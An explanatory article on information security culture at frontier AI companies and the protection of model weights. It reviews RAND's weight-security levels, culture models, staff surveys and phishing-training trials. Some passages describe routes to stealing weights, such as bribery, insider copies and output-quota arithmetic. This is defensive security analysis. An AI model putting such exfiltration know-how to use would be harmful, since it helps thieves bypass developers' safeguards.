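# Information security culture and the protection of frontier AI model weights

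## What information security culture is, and why it matters for model weights

Model weights are the numbers that an AI model learns in training. They encode what the model can do, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Companies that train frontier models, meaning models that match or exceed the most capable of their time, protect the weights through technical controls and through the behaviour of their staff. Software or hardware enforces technical controls, such as encryption, whether or not staff choose to comply. Information security culture is the shared assumptions, values, norms and habits that shape how an organisation's people handle information. It matters wherever a technical control is missing, badly configured or so inconvenient that someone bypasses it.

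### What a thief gains, and who has access

Someone who steals a model's weights avoids almost the entire cost of developing it. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the US research organisation RAND (2024) cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. Besides the weights, the thief needs only computers to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure that the weights fit into. It may be possible to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

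Most of a developer's safeguards do not apply to a stolen copy of its model. A company that serves its model over the internet can screen requests, watch for misuse and close accounts because every request passes through its own machines. It can do none of this when a stolen copy runs on the thief's machines. Any training to refuse dangerous requests carries over to the copy, but whoever holds the weights can undo it with further training. The developer also cannot recall the copy.

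Exfiltration is the copying of data out of an organisation without permission. Exfiltrating weights is fairly hard because a frontier model fills terabytes, which nobody can memorise, and monitoring software has a chance to detect a transfer of that size. The know-how behind the models is harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that it sits in code, documents and people's memories, and that employees can give it away in casual conversation or a conference talk, where technical controls alone cannot stop them. Culture should therefore probably matter less for weights than for an AI company's other secrets. The case for it has to rest on the particular points at which people can disable or bypass the technical controls that protect the weights.

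Many people handle a model while it is in use. Researchers fine-tune it (train it further for some purpose), engineers run it for customers and for the company's own staff, and others configure the storage. Some operations or legal staff may have emergency access that bypasses the usual layers of defence. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed sharply about how many people should have authorised access. Some said that weights could not be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. RAND argued that there is less to disagree about if staff work through a restricted interface, since most uses of a model do not require the ability to read out the whole file.

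An insider threat is the risk that someone with legitimate access will cause harm, whether through malice, pressure or carelessness. RAND's list of attack methods includes bribery, extortion and planting a candidate in a job. Its experts disagreed widely about how feasible such operations are, but generally agreed that insiders are a significant risk. An outsider who steals an employee's login gains that employee's access, so limits on insiders also restrict this kind of intruder.

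### From passwords to habits

The idea that staff habits are part of security predates concern about AI. In 2000 the South African researcher Basie von Solms divided the history of information security into three waves, which *Information Security Culture* (Schlienger and Teufel, 2002) summarises. In the first, which lasted until the early 1980s, technicians protected computers with user names, passwords and access lists, and regarded employees as a risk to be contained by technology. In the second, managers wrote policies and appointed security officers. The third, institutionalisation, which von Solms dated to the late 1990s, brought standards, certification, measurement, and a culture in which employees protect information as a natural part of their daily work. Each wave added to the one before rather than replacing it. Von Solms later added a fourth wave, which tied security to corporate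 governance.

Schlienger and Teufel, at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland, took up the cultural part of the third wave and called it the socio-cultural dimension. They complained that security departments treated users as enemies and then wondered why they resisted. They cited a survey in which almost 96 percent of people favoured passwords for logging in, while roughly half favoured voice, face or fingerprint recognition, which would have left them nothing to remember. The two researchers guessed that fingerprints reminded Europeans of criminal records. People now routinely unlock their phones by face and fingerprint, which suggests that convenience and habit matter at least as much. Whatever their reasons, staff who reject a control will try to avoid it.

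Their remedy was trust between employer and employee, in the philosopher Annette Baier's sense of accepting that another person could harm you while having grounds to expect that they will not. They paired it with careful hiring and suitable technology, and accepted that some risk would remain. This approach is harder to apply to frontier weights. An ordinary company can weigh the remaining risk against the cost of removing it, but a foreign intelligence service seeking model weights needs to bribe or frighten only one trusted person, and the loss is permanent. Trust may still encourage honest reports and willing cooperation, but it is a poor reason to give someone the ability to copy the weights.

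### The levels of culture, and one forbidden copy

Most accounts of what makes up an information security culture draw on Edgar Schein, an American organisational psychologist who described culture in general as having three levels. Artefacts are what a visitor can observe, including what people actually do. Espoused values are what the organisation officially wants, as set out in its policies and mission statements. Shared assumptions lie beneath both and are the beliefs that members no longer notice they hold. Schlienger and Teufel applied these levels to information security. In the same year, Martins and Eloff put more weight on behaviour, which in their view becomes the way things are done over time.

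The fullest adaptation is van Niekerk's (2010) doctoral thesis. *Fostering Information Security Culture Through Integrating Theory and Technology* adds knowledge as a fourth level, in a model that van Niekerk also published with his supervisor, Rossouw von Solms. Writers on ordinary company culture can leave knowledge out because an employer may assume that an accountant knows accounting. But an employer can't assume that the accountant knows how to do the accounts securely, or that a gifted machine-learning researcher knows how to do research securely.

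A hypothetical but ordinary case shows how the levels fit together. A researcher is looking for a fault in a model and wants to copy the weights to the team's own server, where the debugging tools are. The written policy forbids this, but colleagues do it anyway.

| Level | What it covers | In the case of the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Artefacts | Observable behaviour, systems and routines | Copies on team servers, some of them forgotten |
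| Espoused values | Policies and official principles | A rule that weights stay in central, monitored storage |
| Shared assumptions | Beliefs that staff take for granted | A copy for one afternoon harms nobody, and a late fix harms everybody |
| Knowledge | What to protect, how and why | Few know that files left over from training count as weights, or how to debug without a copy |

On Schein's account, as van Niekerk relates it, people stop noticing a belief when acting on it keeps working. The assumption in the third row formed this way, because every earlier copy ended with a repaired model and no visible loss. A newcomer reads the rule in the first week, but after watching the team for a month, learns to do what the team does. The copies accumulate outside the defences around the main store. RAND lists such copies, including "a copy some researcher has made that was meant to be temporary",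 among the ways attackers reach weights. In a parallel case that RAND cites from outside AI, someone stole a laptop on which an employee of the US Department of Veterans Affairs kept copies of records on 17.5 million veterans and serving personnel.

In van Niekerk's model, what the company should do depends on which level is at fault. The model borrows supply and demand from economics. Management demands a certain amount of security effort through its policies, and employees supply what they are willing and able to give. When the two match, behaviour is predictable. If the company merely rewrites the rule in sterner language, demand rises but supply does not, and van Niekerk expects staff behaviour to become less predictable. A training course will help if the researchers did not know that the copy was dangerous or that another method existed, but it will do little if they knew and thought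 the rule silly. In that case managers can try to persuade them, involve them in drafting the rule, or relax it to something people will follow. Van Niekerk concedes that relaxing the rule may leave the culture slightly less secure but more predictable.

The researchers may also be right about their work, and the rule may have left them no way to do it. ENISA's *Cyber Security Culture in organisations* (2017), a guide from the European Union's network and information security agency, warns against forcing employees to choose between doing their job and complying with policy. In the example, following that advice means building a debugging tool that works on the central copy. RAND similarly recommends a software interface that reduces the risk of illegitimate copying, along with central storage from which researchers cannot simply make another copy. Once these are in place, the team's beliefs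 about afternoon copies hardly affect whether new ones are made. Those beliefs still matter for the old copies that nobody has admitted to, for the engineer who can grant an exception, and for whether managers will pay for the tool.

Van Niekerk treats the overall security of a culture as roughly the average strength of its four levels, so that a lot of knowledge can partly make up for poor attitudes. This is a weakness when the model is applied to weights, because an attacker can exploit the weakest point. RAND observes that if one badly protected copy exists, a thief can take the weights however good the rest of the security is, and that spending on one kind of defence does not compensate for a gap in another. Van Niekerk partly allows for this by calling a culture undesirable when its levels are not aligned, even if their average is high, because staff may still break a rule that conflicts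 with their beliefs. Checking whether the levels are aligned is more useful than averaging them for model weights, which a thief needs to steal only once.

### What carries over from safety culture

Schlienger and Teufel took much of their practical advice from safety culture, the shared norms and habits that help organisations in fields such as nuclear power and aviation prevent accidents. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group introduced the concept after the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, and Schlienger and Teufel thought it needed only small changes to apply to information security. They divided responsibility as the nuclear model does. Top management sets the policy, pays for it, and stays responsible even if it appoints a security chief. Department managers put the policy into practice and set an example. Individuals check that they understand their task, act with care and report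 anything abnormal.

The two fields agree most closely on reporting. Schlienger and Teufel count confessing to a breach as secure behaviour and would punish only malice, because an organisation that hears about mistakes can learn from them. RAND likewise wants it to be "very easy and blameless" to report a lost or stolen device. In the example above, the company would probably find more forgotten copies by offering an amnesty to anyone who declares one than by threatening dismissal. However, a spy has every reason to describe a theft as a mistake, a problem that reactor crews seldom face. A company can forgive honest mistakes more freely if it also keeps access logs that staff cannot edit, because it can check confessions against them.

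The larger difference between safety and security is that security involves an opponent. Attackers study the defenses and move to whatever the defenders have neglected, so a habit that protected the weights last year may not protect them now. They also try to leave no trace. Accidents tend to be noticed, whereas RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. If people come to take for granted whatever seems to work, a team can go on believing that a shortcut is harmless after an attacker has used it to steal the weights. Organizations learn about safety from near misses, but they see fewer of them in security, so they have to test themselves with staged attacks.

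Safety culture and security culture also differ on secrecy. People working on safety want accounts of failures to spread, so that other teams and companies can avoid repeating them. But an account of an open route to the weights is useful to thieves until someone closes the route, and perhaps afterwards. RAND grades protection from SL1, which stops amateurs, to SL5, which is meant to stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states. Towards the upper end, it would have companies treat the details of their weight security as sensitive information. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make compartmentalisation the organising principle for protecting know-how: the company divides information, people and systems so that fewer individuals hold the complete picture. At the strictest levels, that can extend to limits on researchers' travel and communication. An AI company needs both cultures,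 but they will lead to different answers on a question as basic as who may read an incident report.

### Is the term too vague to be useful?

Critics of the concept object that it promises more than it delivers. They say the label covers familiar techniques such as training, policy and persuasion, and adds the hope that secure behaviour will one day become second nature. They also say it encourages managers to think of culture as a single thing that they set from the top and can easily adjust. Inconsistent definitions in the literature strengthen the critics' case. Some writers use the term for a goal, a state in which staff protect information without having to think about it. Others use it for whatever staff habitually do, good or bad. A careless company has no security culture in the first sense and a bad one in the second. Practitioners often use the term more narrowly, to mean that staff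 are aware of the risks and follow the policy.

Later definitions address the criticism about control from the top fairly well. They describe a culture that changes over time, shaped by national law and custom as well as by management, and they recognise that departments and grades can have their own subcultures, some of which work against the official one. ENISA holds that culture "must be formed with employees, rather than imposed upon them", and that no single programme suits every organisation, though it still wants senior managers to back the effort visibly. Van Niekerk, following Schein, considers culture one of the most stable parts of an organisation and expects attempts to change it to meet anxiety and resistance. These accounts do not seem to treat culture as something a chief executive can simply adjust. They also better fit an AI company, where researchers who copy weights may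 work a floor away from an infrastructure team that would never do so.

The charge of vagueness is harder to answer. ENISA's definition covers knowledge, beliefs, perceptions, attitudes, assumptions, norms and values, as well as the behaviour that reflects them, and it is difficult to think of any conduct it would exclude. If a definition also counts secure behaviour as part of the culture, then a good culture goes with secure behaviour by definition, whatever happens in practice.

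Van Niekerk's model avoids that circularity by treating artefacts, meaning what people actually do, as the effect of the other three levels. Researchers can then ask whether the beliefs and knowledge of staff, together with what management demands, predict what staff do with the weights. Van Niekerk's thesis does not answer this question. It assumes for illustration that the levels fit on a common scale, provides no way to measure them, and acknowledges that the model has limited practical use until someone can measure them. Researchers have usually tried to do so with questionnaires, which record what employees say they believe and do.

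## What surveys and field experiments show about culture and behaviour

*Developing a cyber security culture* (Uchendu, Nurse and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 58 papers on security culture from the previous ten years and found that 36 of them tried to measure culture, mostly with questionnaires. These surveys cover culture broadly but mainly record opinions. Other researchers have recorded behaviour in field experiments, sending employees simulated scam emails and counting how many click, but these experiments test only the effects of training.

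### How a culture questionnaire works

One of the more thoroughly documented instruments is the Information Security Culture Assessment, which the South African researcher Adéle da Veiga developed with colleagues. In *Defining and identifying dominant information security cultures and subcultures*, da Veiga and Martins (2017) used it at a global bank. The assessment has three parts. In the first, employees answer mostly yes-or-no questions about awareness, such as whether they have read the security policy and know what a security incident is. In the last, they state their office and job level and whether they work in IT.

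The middle part measures culture by having employees rate statements on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The statements fall under ten headings: information assets, security management, change, user management, policies, trust, leadership, training and awareness, privacy, and the security programme. One policy statement is "The contents of the Information Security Policy are easy to understand". Employees also rate whether managers see security as important (leadership) and whether they themselves accept some inconvenience, such as locking away confidential documents (change). The average across all statements is the organisation's score, and any statement that averages below 4 points to something the organisation could improve.

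The questionnaire's reliability is between 0.764 and 0.877, where 1 is perfect, so its results are fairly consistent. But as da Veiga and Martins point out, a consistent questionnaire can still measure the wrong thing. Many of the statements are also hard to disagree with. A researcher could sincerely agree that the company should monitor compliance with its security policy and then copy model weights to a team server.

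The bank surveyed all its staff four times over eight years. By the last survey it operated in twelve countries.

| Year | Staff invited | Responses | Mean score (out of 5) | Agreement with statements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | about 4,900 | 1,941 (40%) | 3.89 | 75.7% |
| 2007 | about 5,300 | 1,571 (30%) | 4.00 | 81.7% |
| 2010 | about 7,000 | 2,320 (33%) | 3.76 | 75.7% |
| 2013 | about 8,200 | 2,159 (26%) | 4.10 | 83.6% |

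After each survey, the bank's security officer addressed the lowest-scoring statements through monthly emails, a brochure and presentations at the offices. Between 2006 and 2013, the share of staff who found the policy easy to understand rose from 55.1% to 70.1%, and the share who had read it rose from 54.6% to 64.1%.

da Veiga and Martins credit the campaign with the improvement, but their design can't establish that. There was no comparison group, and the proportion of staff who answered fell from 40% to 26%, so the later scores may come from a keener set of people. Statements picked because they scored badly also tend to do better next time, whatever anyone does about them. The dip in 2010, which the two researchers link to a restructuring, is odd as well. Every office with a published mean that year scored at least 3.86, which is hard to square with 3.76 for the bank as a whole.

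### What an average can hide

da Veiga and Martins were mainly interested in subcultures, meaning groups whose shared values and perceptions differ from those of the majority. They identified them by testing whether one group's mean score differed significantly from another's. Executives, managers and other staff scored about the same. IT staff scored higher than everyone else in 2006 (3.99 against 3.88) and in 2013 (4.15 against 4.09), with no significant gap in the two surveys between.

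The clearest differences were between offices. In 2013 Sydney scored 4.04 and London 4.05, while Zurich scored 4.35 and Mauritius 4.49. All four averages were above the threshold of 4, so none indicated a need for improvement, but 55.3% of respondents in Sydney had read the security policy, compared with 86.5% in Zurich. The comparison is rough because only 15 people answered in Zurich and 13 in Mauritius.

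A small group can score badly on a survey without changing the overall score much. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, of whom 1,960 average 4.10 and 40 average 2.50. The company's mean is then 4.07. If those 40 people administer the servers that hold the model weights, the company has a serious problem that doesn't show in the mean. Breaking the results down by team helps only up to a point. Da Veiga and Martins left out groups with fewer than five responses, for good reason. Their significance test can also miss a large difference in a small team while detecting a trivial one between large departments. For the few dozen people who may be able to read the weights, interviews and access logs would probably be more informative than a survey score.

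### Do better scores go with safer behaviour?

Surveys often ask employees to predict their own conduct. For *Key drivers of information security culture*, Suorsa, Helo and Petman (2026) surveyed a European energy retailer, where 610 employees (29%) replied. One of the 18 questions described an employee who shares a password with a co-worker and asked how likely the respondent was to do the same. The researchers then used factor analysis, a statistical method that groups questions people tend to answer alike. They found three groups, concerning managers' engagement with security, its place in performance appraisals, and responsibility for reporting problems. Factor analysis cannot show that any of these strengthens a culture or prevents theft, although the researchers call them "key drivers".

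To test whether culture scores predict behaviour, researchers need a record of behaviour that does not come from the same questionnaire. *Individual and Contextual Variables of Cyber Security Behaviour* (de Bruin, 2022), a master's dissertation at the University of London, used data on 9,468 users from KnowBe4, a company that sells security training, although some measures covered fewer people. The culture scores came from a 28-question survey, and the behaviour scores came from each user's first five simulated phishing emails, which are messages that try to trick the recipient into following a link or giving away a password. Users earned one point each for not clicking, not entering data and not replying, and two more for reporting an email they had not fallen for.

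Together, the culture scores explained about 11% of the variation in behaviour (R² = 0.108). With the other scores held constant, a ten-point rise in the communication score, on a scale of 1 to 100, was associated with a behaviour score about 1.5 points higher, compared with an average of 15.7. But a ten-point rise in the score for compliance with policy was associated with a behaviour score about 1.2 points lower. The score for attitudes was associated with slightly worse behaviour when de Bruin analysed it alone and with better behaviour in the combined analysis. Such a reversal can happen when the scores are strongly correlated with each other, and it makes the individual figures hard to trust.

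De Bruin found no significant link between behaviour and the number of training sessions a user had taken. Higher scores on a test of security knowledge were associated with safer behaviour, but explained less than 2% of the variation. KnowBe4 did not disclose all its questions or its exact scoring, so it is difficult to tell whether the weak results are due to the culture itself or to how the survey measured it. Either way, a high survey score is weak evidence that staff will resist a deceptive email.

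A larger sample does not by itself establish cause and effect. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) cites a study by Kweon and colleagues of 7,089 Korean organisations, in which those that spent more time on security training had fewer incidents. Training may have prevented incidents, but organisations that invest in it probably also invest in better software and more security staff, which could also explain the correlation.

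The difficulty is worse when one questionnaire, filled in once, measures both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. If employees who say their managers care about security also say that they follow the rules, the managers may have influenced them. But careful people may also pay more attention to what managers say about security, or some people may tick "agree" to everything. Employees who break rules have a reason not to admit it, even in an anonymous survey, and those who ignore security rules may not respond at all.

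The studies have not converged on a short list of causes either. *Everyday Cyber Security in Organisations* (Ertan, Crossland and colleagues, 2018), a review for the UK Cabinet Office, describes a 2014 review by Sommestad and colleagues of 29 quantitative studies of compliance with security policies. Those studies had examined more than 60 variables. Ertan and colleagues judged the wider evidence too inconsistent to support any firm recommendation about what works.

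The 58 papers that Uchendu and colleagues reviewed agree more about which factors should matter. Support from top management came up in 34 of them, security policy in 27, awareness in 24 and training in 21. Only six discussed trust, and some of those did not make clear who should trust whom. These figures count how often researchers considered a factor important, not how much effect it has, and a factor can become popular because researchers take their lists from earlier papers.

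Uchendu and colleagues found that few of the proposed methods for building a security culture had been tested in a real organisation, especially over a long period. They also warned against treating knowledge as a proxy for behaviour. In one study they describe, only three in ten employees said before a training session that they would never give anyone their password. Afterwards, all the employees knew not to. This shows that they had understood the training, but refusing a colleague who is locked out an hour before a deadline would be harder.

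### What trials of phishing training found

Randomised trials can show cause and effect because they assign people to groups by chance, so that the groups differ only in what the researchers give them. The best-known trials in security test embedded phishing training, in which an employer sends staff simulated phishing emails and anyone who falls for one immediately sees a page explaining the mistake.

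*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) describes a 15-month trial that ETH Zurich researchers ran with a company employing more than 56,000 people in logistics, finance, transport and IT. The trial covered 14,773 employees. Some saw a training page after a dangerous action, such as submitting a password, and others did not. Working through the training material was voluntary.

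Employees in the training group fell for more of the later emails than other employees did. The researchers suggest that training may have given staff a false sense that the company's IT department would protect them. Short warnings at the top of suspicious emails did reduce dangerous clicks, and longer warnings that listed the reasons for suspicion worked no better.

More encouragingly, the same trial found that staff as a group could help detect phishing. The company added a button for reporting suspicious emails, and employees kept using it throughout the 15 months. Their reports exposed hundreds of real phishing campaigns that were new to the company, and came quickly enough to suggest that it could detect a new campaign within minutes. A good security culture should encourage reporting, which does not depend on everyone being careful. If a few people out of a thousand report an email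 quickly, the company can delete it from the other inboxes.

A larger trial followed at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system in California. Ho and colleagues analysed eight months of simulated phishing in 2023, with ten different emails and more than 19,500 employees. The hospital randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups. Employees in the control group who clicked saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw training. The training was either a fixed page or an interactive exercise, and was either general or specific to the email that had fooled them.

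Phishing training lowered the average failure rate by only about two percentage points, and the choice of email mattered far more. According to the trade news site HR Dive, 1.8% of recipients clicked on a request to update their Outlook password, but 30.8% clicked on a supposed change to the holiday policy. A company without a control group could therefore conclude that training had worked when it had only sent emails that were easier to recognise as phishing. Several earlier studies that reported falling click rates had no control group.

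Ho and colleagues also looked at why the training did so little. In a typical exercise only about 10% of recipients clicked, so the other 90% received no training. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, and staff formally completed fewer than a quarter of them. Those who completed the interactive version were 19% less likely to click on a later email, but they may already have been more careful. The researchers found no link between how recently an employee had taken the hospital's compulsory annual security course and whether the employee clicked.

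Other trials generally had similar results. An earlier one by Caputo and colleagues found no significant difference between trained and untrained staff over three rounds of emails. A follow-up by the Zurich group, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), found small improvements from training, but employees who only received an email warning of consequences for failing future tests did just as well, so the benefit seems to come more from the reminder than from the lesson.

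These trials test one tool for changing behaviour, not culture as a whole. None of them randomly assigned some offices to have attentive managers or colleagues who speak up. Such an experiment would be difficult because colleagues share a culture. Researchers can show a training page to one employee and withhold it from the next, but to test culture they would have to randomise many whole offices or companies.

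RAND recommends phishing drills, which can help a company that guards model weights check whether staff report attacks quickly, but they are a weak way to stop clicks. During the UC San Diego trial, more than 56% of employees clicked on at least one of the links, and an intruder may need only one success. The researchers advised organisations to put more effort into two-factor authentication, which requires proof of identity besides the password, and password managers that refuse to fill in a password on the wrong website. Both still offer some protection after an employee has been fooled.

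### Do staff break rules because the rules cost too much?

The computer scientist Angela Sasse and colleagues explain insecure behaviour mainly by the effort that security demands. In *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham argued that employees weigh the drawbacks and benefits of following a rule, and will put up with only a limited amount of extra work for security. Each new password, form or approval uses up some of this "compliance budget". Once it runs out, people work around the rules, even if they know them well and accept the reasons for them. On this view, more training can make matters worse, because it also takes time.

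The phishing trials fit this account reasonably well. Hospital staff closed the training pages within seconds, perhaps because they had patients to see. Employees in the Zurich trial kept using a reporting button that took almost no effort. Ertan and colleagues also observe that people who find a policy unfair or too time-consuming are likely to look for a more convenient way to work. They cite research suggesting that rewards often fail when breaking the rule is worth more to the employee than the reward.

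Culture researchers accept that effort matters. da Veiga and Martins list task pressure and the usability of systems among the influences on culture, and Suorsa and colleagues asked employees whether complying was "easy and frictionless". But in their approach, culture partly determines how much inconvenience people will tolerate. Two teams may face the same awkward procedure, and one may follow it because its members think it worthwhile or would be embarrassed to skip it. Ertan and colleagues also describe a study in which habit played an important part in compliance. This complicates the idea of a budget, because people acting out of habit may not weigh the effort at all.

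The bank's results are consistent with this reply, since its offices differed even though they all worked under one global policy. The results do not prove it, because the same rule may take more time to follow in a busy office than in a quiet one. The question is hard to settle with surveys, since employees who dislike security are likely to describe it as a nuisance. A better test would make a secure procedure easier for some teams, have managers promote the existing procedure in other teams, and compare how the teams behaved.

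A company can remove needless effort without waiting for that test. If it gives researchers an easier approved way to work with model weights, it can tell from its logs within weeks whether they are making fewer unauthorised copies. The bank, by contrast, took seven years to raise its culture score by 0.21 points, and da Veiga and Martins reported no accompanying change in behaviour or breaches.

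## What security experts ask of AI companies, and how the companies rate

AI companies depend heavily on expert judgement about how to protect model weights, because nobody can run trials on their theft. A hospital can find out within months whether a training page reduces clicks on scam emails, but thefts of model weights are rare, often stay hidden and would do too much harm to allow. RAND gathered expert judgement for its 2024 report.

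### How RAND built its scale

The report draws mainly on interviews with 32 people, although its conclusion gives the number as 31. Eighteen of them worked or had worked at frontier AI companies. Eight were senior security staff, six held other senior posts, and four were independent AI experts who had previously worked at such companies. Those still employed there had a stake in what the measures would cost. The other interviewees were six government specialists in national security, six experts from the security industry and two specialists in insider threats.

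RAND's team also drew on published research, security reports and press coverage. They sorted attackers into five groups by budget, staff and time, then listed 38 ways to steal weights. They looked for a real case of each method. Where they found none, they relied on the experts' word that the method was likely to work or that secret cases existed. The experts estimated each group's chance of success with each method on a scale from 1 (up to 20%) to 5 (more than 80%), and revised their estimates through rounds of feedback and in-person workshops. The team then placed each security measure at the lowest security level whose attackers could feasibly use the method it blocks, and adjusted the lists after consulting further.

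The experts thought that methods aimed at people would work well for capable attackers. For both bribery and extortion, they gave the two weakest groups a score of 1, criminal syndicates and insiders a 4, and the top-priority operations of leading states a 5. Planting a candidate in a job scored 1 for the criminal syndicates and 5 for the state operations. These estimates are for a target with ordinary security, and an attempt counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain.

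These are also some of the less reliable numbers in the report. The experts disagreed much more about human methods than about hacking, and most commented on fewer than half of the 38 methods.

### What each level asks of staff

RAND lists the measures that concern staff under several headings, including personnel security, security team capacity and "other organization policies". Each security level includes all the measures from the levels below it.

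| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources of such an attack | Main additions concerning staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security training for new employees |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Regular training, phishing drills, blameless reporting of lost devices, management's public backing for a security mindset |
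| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million, or one insider with access | Easy reporting of risks to leadership, an insider threat programme |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A security team with a veto, leak prevention above other goals, integrity tests |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Nobody works alone with the system; bodyguards or similar protection for key staff |

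In 2024 RAND considered SL5 out of reach, because some of the necessary technology did not yet exist.

The staff measures at SL1 and SL2 are mostly the training and awareness work that ordinary companies already do. The phishing drills at SL2 are meant to "identify and educate" employees who break the rules, but trials of such training found that employees learned little from it. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

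RAND's measures against insider threats begin at SL3. At that level, a company checks the background of every employee, and every six months it screens anyone with access to the weights or other sensitive systems. It trains staff to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, and tells them that it monitors their interactions with the weights. To support the emphasis on reporting, RAND cites a US Department of Defense study of employees convicted of exfiltration. In almost 40% of the cases, people had noticed worrying behaviour or a change in behaviour before the arrest. This is some of the more direct evidence that attentive colleagues could help, but it covers only people who were caught and doesn't show how many innocent employees behave in the same ways.

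At SL3, RAND suggests that a company may want to warn employees that it will aggressively prosecute any tampering with sensitive files or systems, including through negligence. This seems to work against the blameless reporting policy at SL2. That policy covers only lost or stolen devices, so the threat of prosecution would discourage staff from admitting to a forgotten copy of the weights.

At SL4, RAND asks more of senior managers, who have to give the security team "unreasonable" power to resist developers, product managers and the leadership itself. The team can veto decisions about networks, products and the workplace "formally and in practice", even when the decision matters commercially. Employees should also know how to report illegitimate access outside the company, for example to the FBI, in case a senior official is involved. For people with direct access to the weights, RAND recommends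 checks like those in the Personnel Reliability Program, which the US military uses for staff who work with nuclear weapons.

A company's written policy can give its security team a veto over launches, but the team may be afraid to use it. To find out whether the veto works in practice, an outsider could ask how often the team has delayed a launch and what happened to the people who did so. The answers would be better evidence of the company's culture than whether staff agree that security is important.

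### Replacing instructions with code

At SL3, RAND also recommends that companies enforce security policies through code whenever feasible, rather than rely on people to follow instructions. For example, a company can disable links in emails from outside and block unapproved USB devices. To show what can happen otherwise, RAND cites the millions of emails meant for the US military, whose addresses end in .mil, that people sent to Mali, whose addresses end in .ml. Software can block such messages even though training will not stop people from mistyping addresses.

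At RAND's Security Level 3 (SL3), even authorised staff don't have unrestricted access to model weights. They may use functions that the security team has reviewed, or work in a sealed room on a network with no outside connection. A third option lets researchers run any code on a secure server but limits how much data they can take out. In RAND's example, the limit is 1 GB a month for each approved researcher.

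The time a thief needs is the amount of data to steal divided by the total monthly quota of the accounts involved. Suppose the weights fill 1 TB, or 1,000 GB. RAND advises companies to assume that a thief can manage with a tenth of that or less, because a model still works fairly well when its weights are stored less precisely, and because part of a model may be enough to be dangerous. To steal 100 GB, one researcher who used a whole quota of 1 GB a month would need 100 months, or more than eight years, by which time the model would probably be obsolete. Fifty researchers acting together would need two months.

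Fifty researchers are unlikely to conspire, but an intruder could take over fifty accounts, and the company would then have two months to notice. RAND suggests limiting the number of accounts with a quota to, for example, 50, but elsewhere in SL3 it allows up to 100 people this type of access, which would cut the time to one month. It also suggests keeping total output below about 1% of the size of the weights per year. That is 10 GB for a 1 TB model, whereas fifty full quotas come to 600 GB a year. A company that adopted RAND's example would therefore need to cap the whole group's output as well as each researcher's.

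With a quota in place, the company depends much less on any one researcher's honesty and more on the people who set the quota, grant exceptions or edit the code that enforces it. RAND calls for at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, and at SL4 it adds a delay of at least 24 hours so that others can spot and block a malicious change. Neither measure helps much if reviewers habitually approve their colleagues' work without reading it.

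Human judgement matters even at SL5, where RAND would let up to 50 GB a month leave a completely isolated network, as much as fifty SL3 quotas. The protection comes from requiring that such transfers be rare and that several people review and approve each one.

Companies will also face pressure to grant exceptions. RAND notes that popular software for debugging models and for interpretability research (the study of how models work internally) needs full access to the weights, so it fails the SL3 requirements. Until someone builds tools that work within the limits, a company has to either refuse useful research or let people bypass the control. Quotas will also become less useful if much smaller models become dangerous, since a thief could extract one sooner.

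### Where the experts disagreed

The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued mainly over details at SL3. They disagreed much more about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

Experts disagreed about how many people should have access, and RAND set limits that depend on the kind of access. At SL3, up to 100 people may run their own code with limited output, up to 50 may work directly with the weights on an isolated network, and up to 20 may make copies. Only the limit on copying is close to the "low tens" that the strictest experts wanted for everyone with access. The experts also disagreed about limits on output. Some considered them extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others said they would not work and would severely harm legitimate use.

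The most controversial measures at SL4 and SL5 were those that the experts expected to harm "productivity, collaboration, and culture". In the chapters and detailed benchmarks that contain its recommendations, RAND recommends many of the habits that make up a security culture, but it uses the word "culture" only here, for something that security might damage. RAND does not define the word there, but probably means the openness and easy cooperation that researchers value.

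Burdensome controls can also use up employees' limited willingness to comply, known as their compliance budget. Enforcing controls in code makes them harder to evade, but a frustrated research director can still demand an exemption.

The experts agreed more readily on which measures belonged at each level than on which ones provided the most protection. They agreed overwhelmingly on two priorities, both technical: modern, well-run security infrastructure and confidential computing, in which special hardware protects data while a program is using it. Confidential computing was not yet ready for routine use with AI models in mid-2024. RAND's lists are good evidence that experts consider staff measures necessary, but weak evidence of how much protection those measures provide.

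### Secrets that fit into a conversation

In 2026 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's approach to algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. A quota on outgoing data does little to protect such insights, because a description of one may fit on a page, which a researcher could send out within a 1 GB limit or memorize.

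The researchers identified 44 ways for insights to leak. The people they consulted rated human intelligence gathering and weaknesses in a company's own staff and procedures as highly feasible routes for every group of attackers, including amateurs. For stealing weights, the experts had given amateurs the lowest score for bribery and extortion.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels for insights, to match the five for weights. The first two consist mostly of ordinary good practice, though the company starts to compartmentalise information at the second. The third adds formal data classification, insider threat programmes and network segmentation. At the fourth and fifth, a company may need to vet staff to government standards and have them work in isolated facilities shielded against electronic eavesdropping. It may need government help to do all of this.

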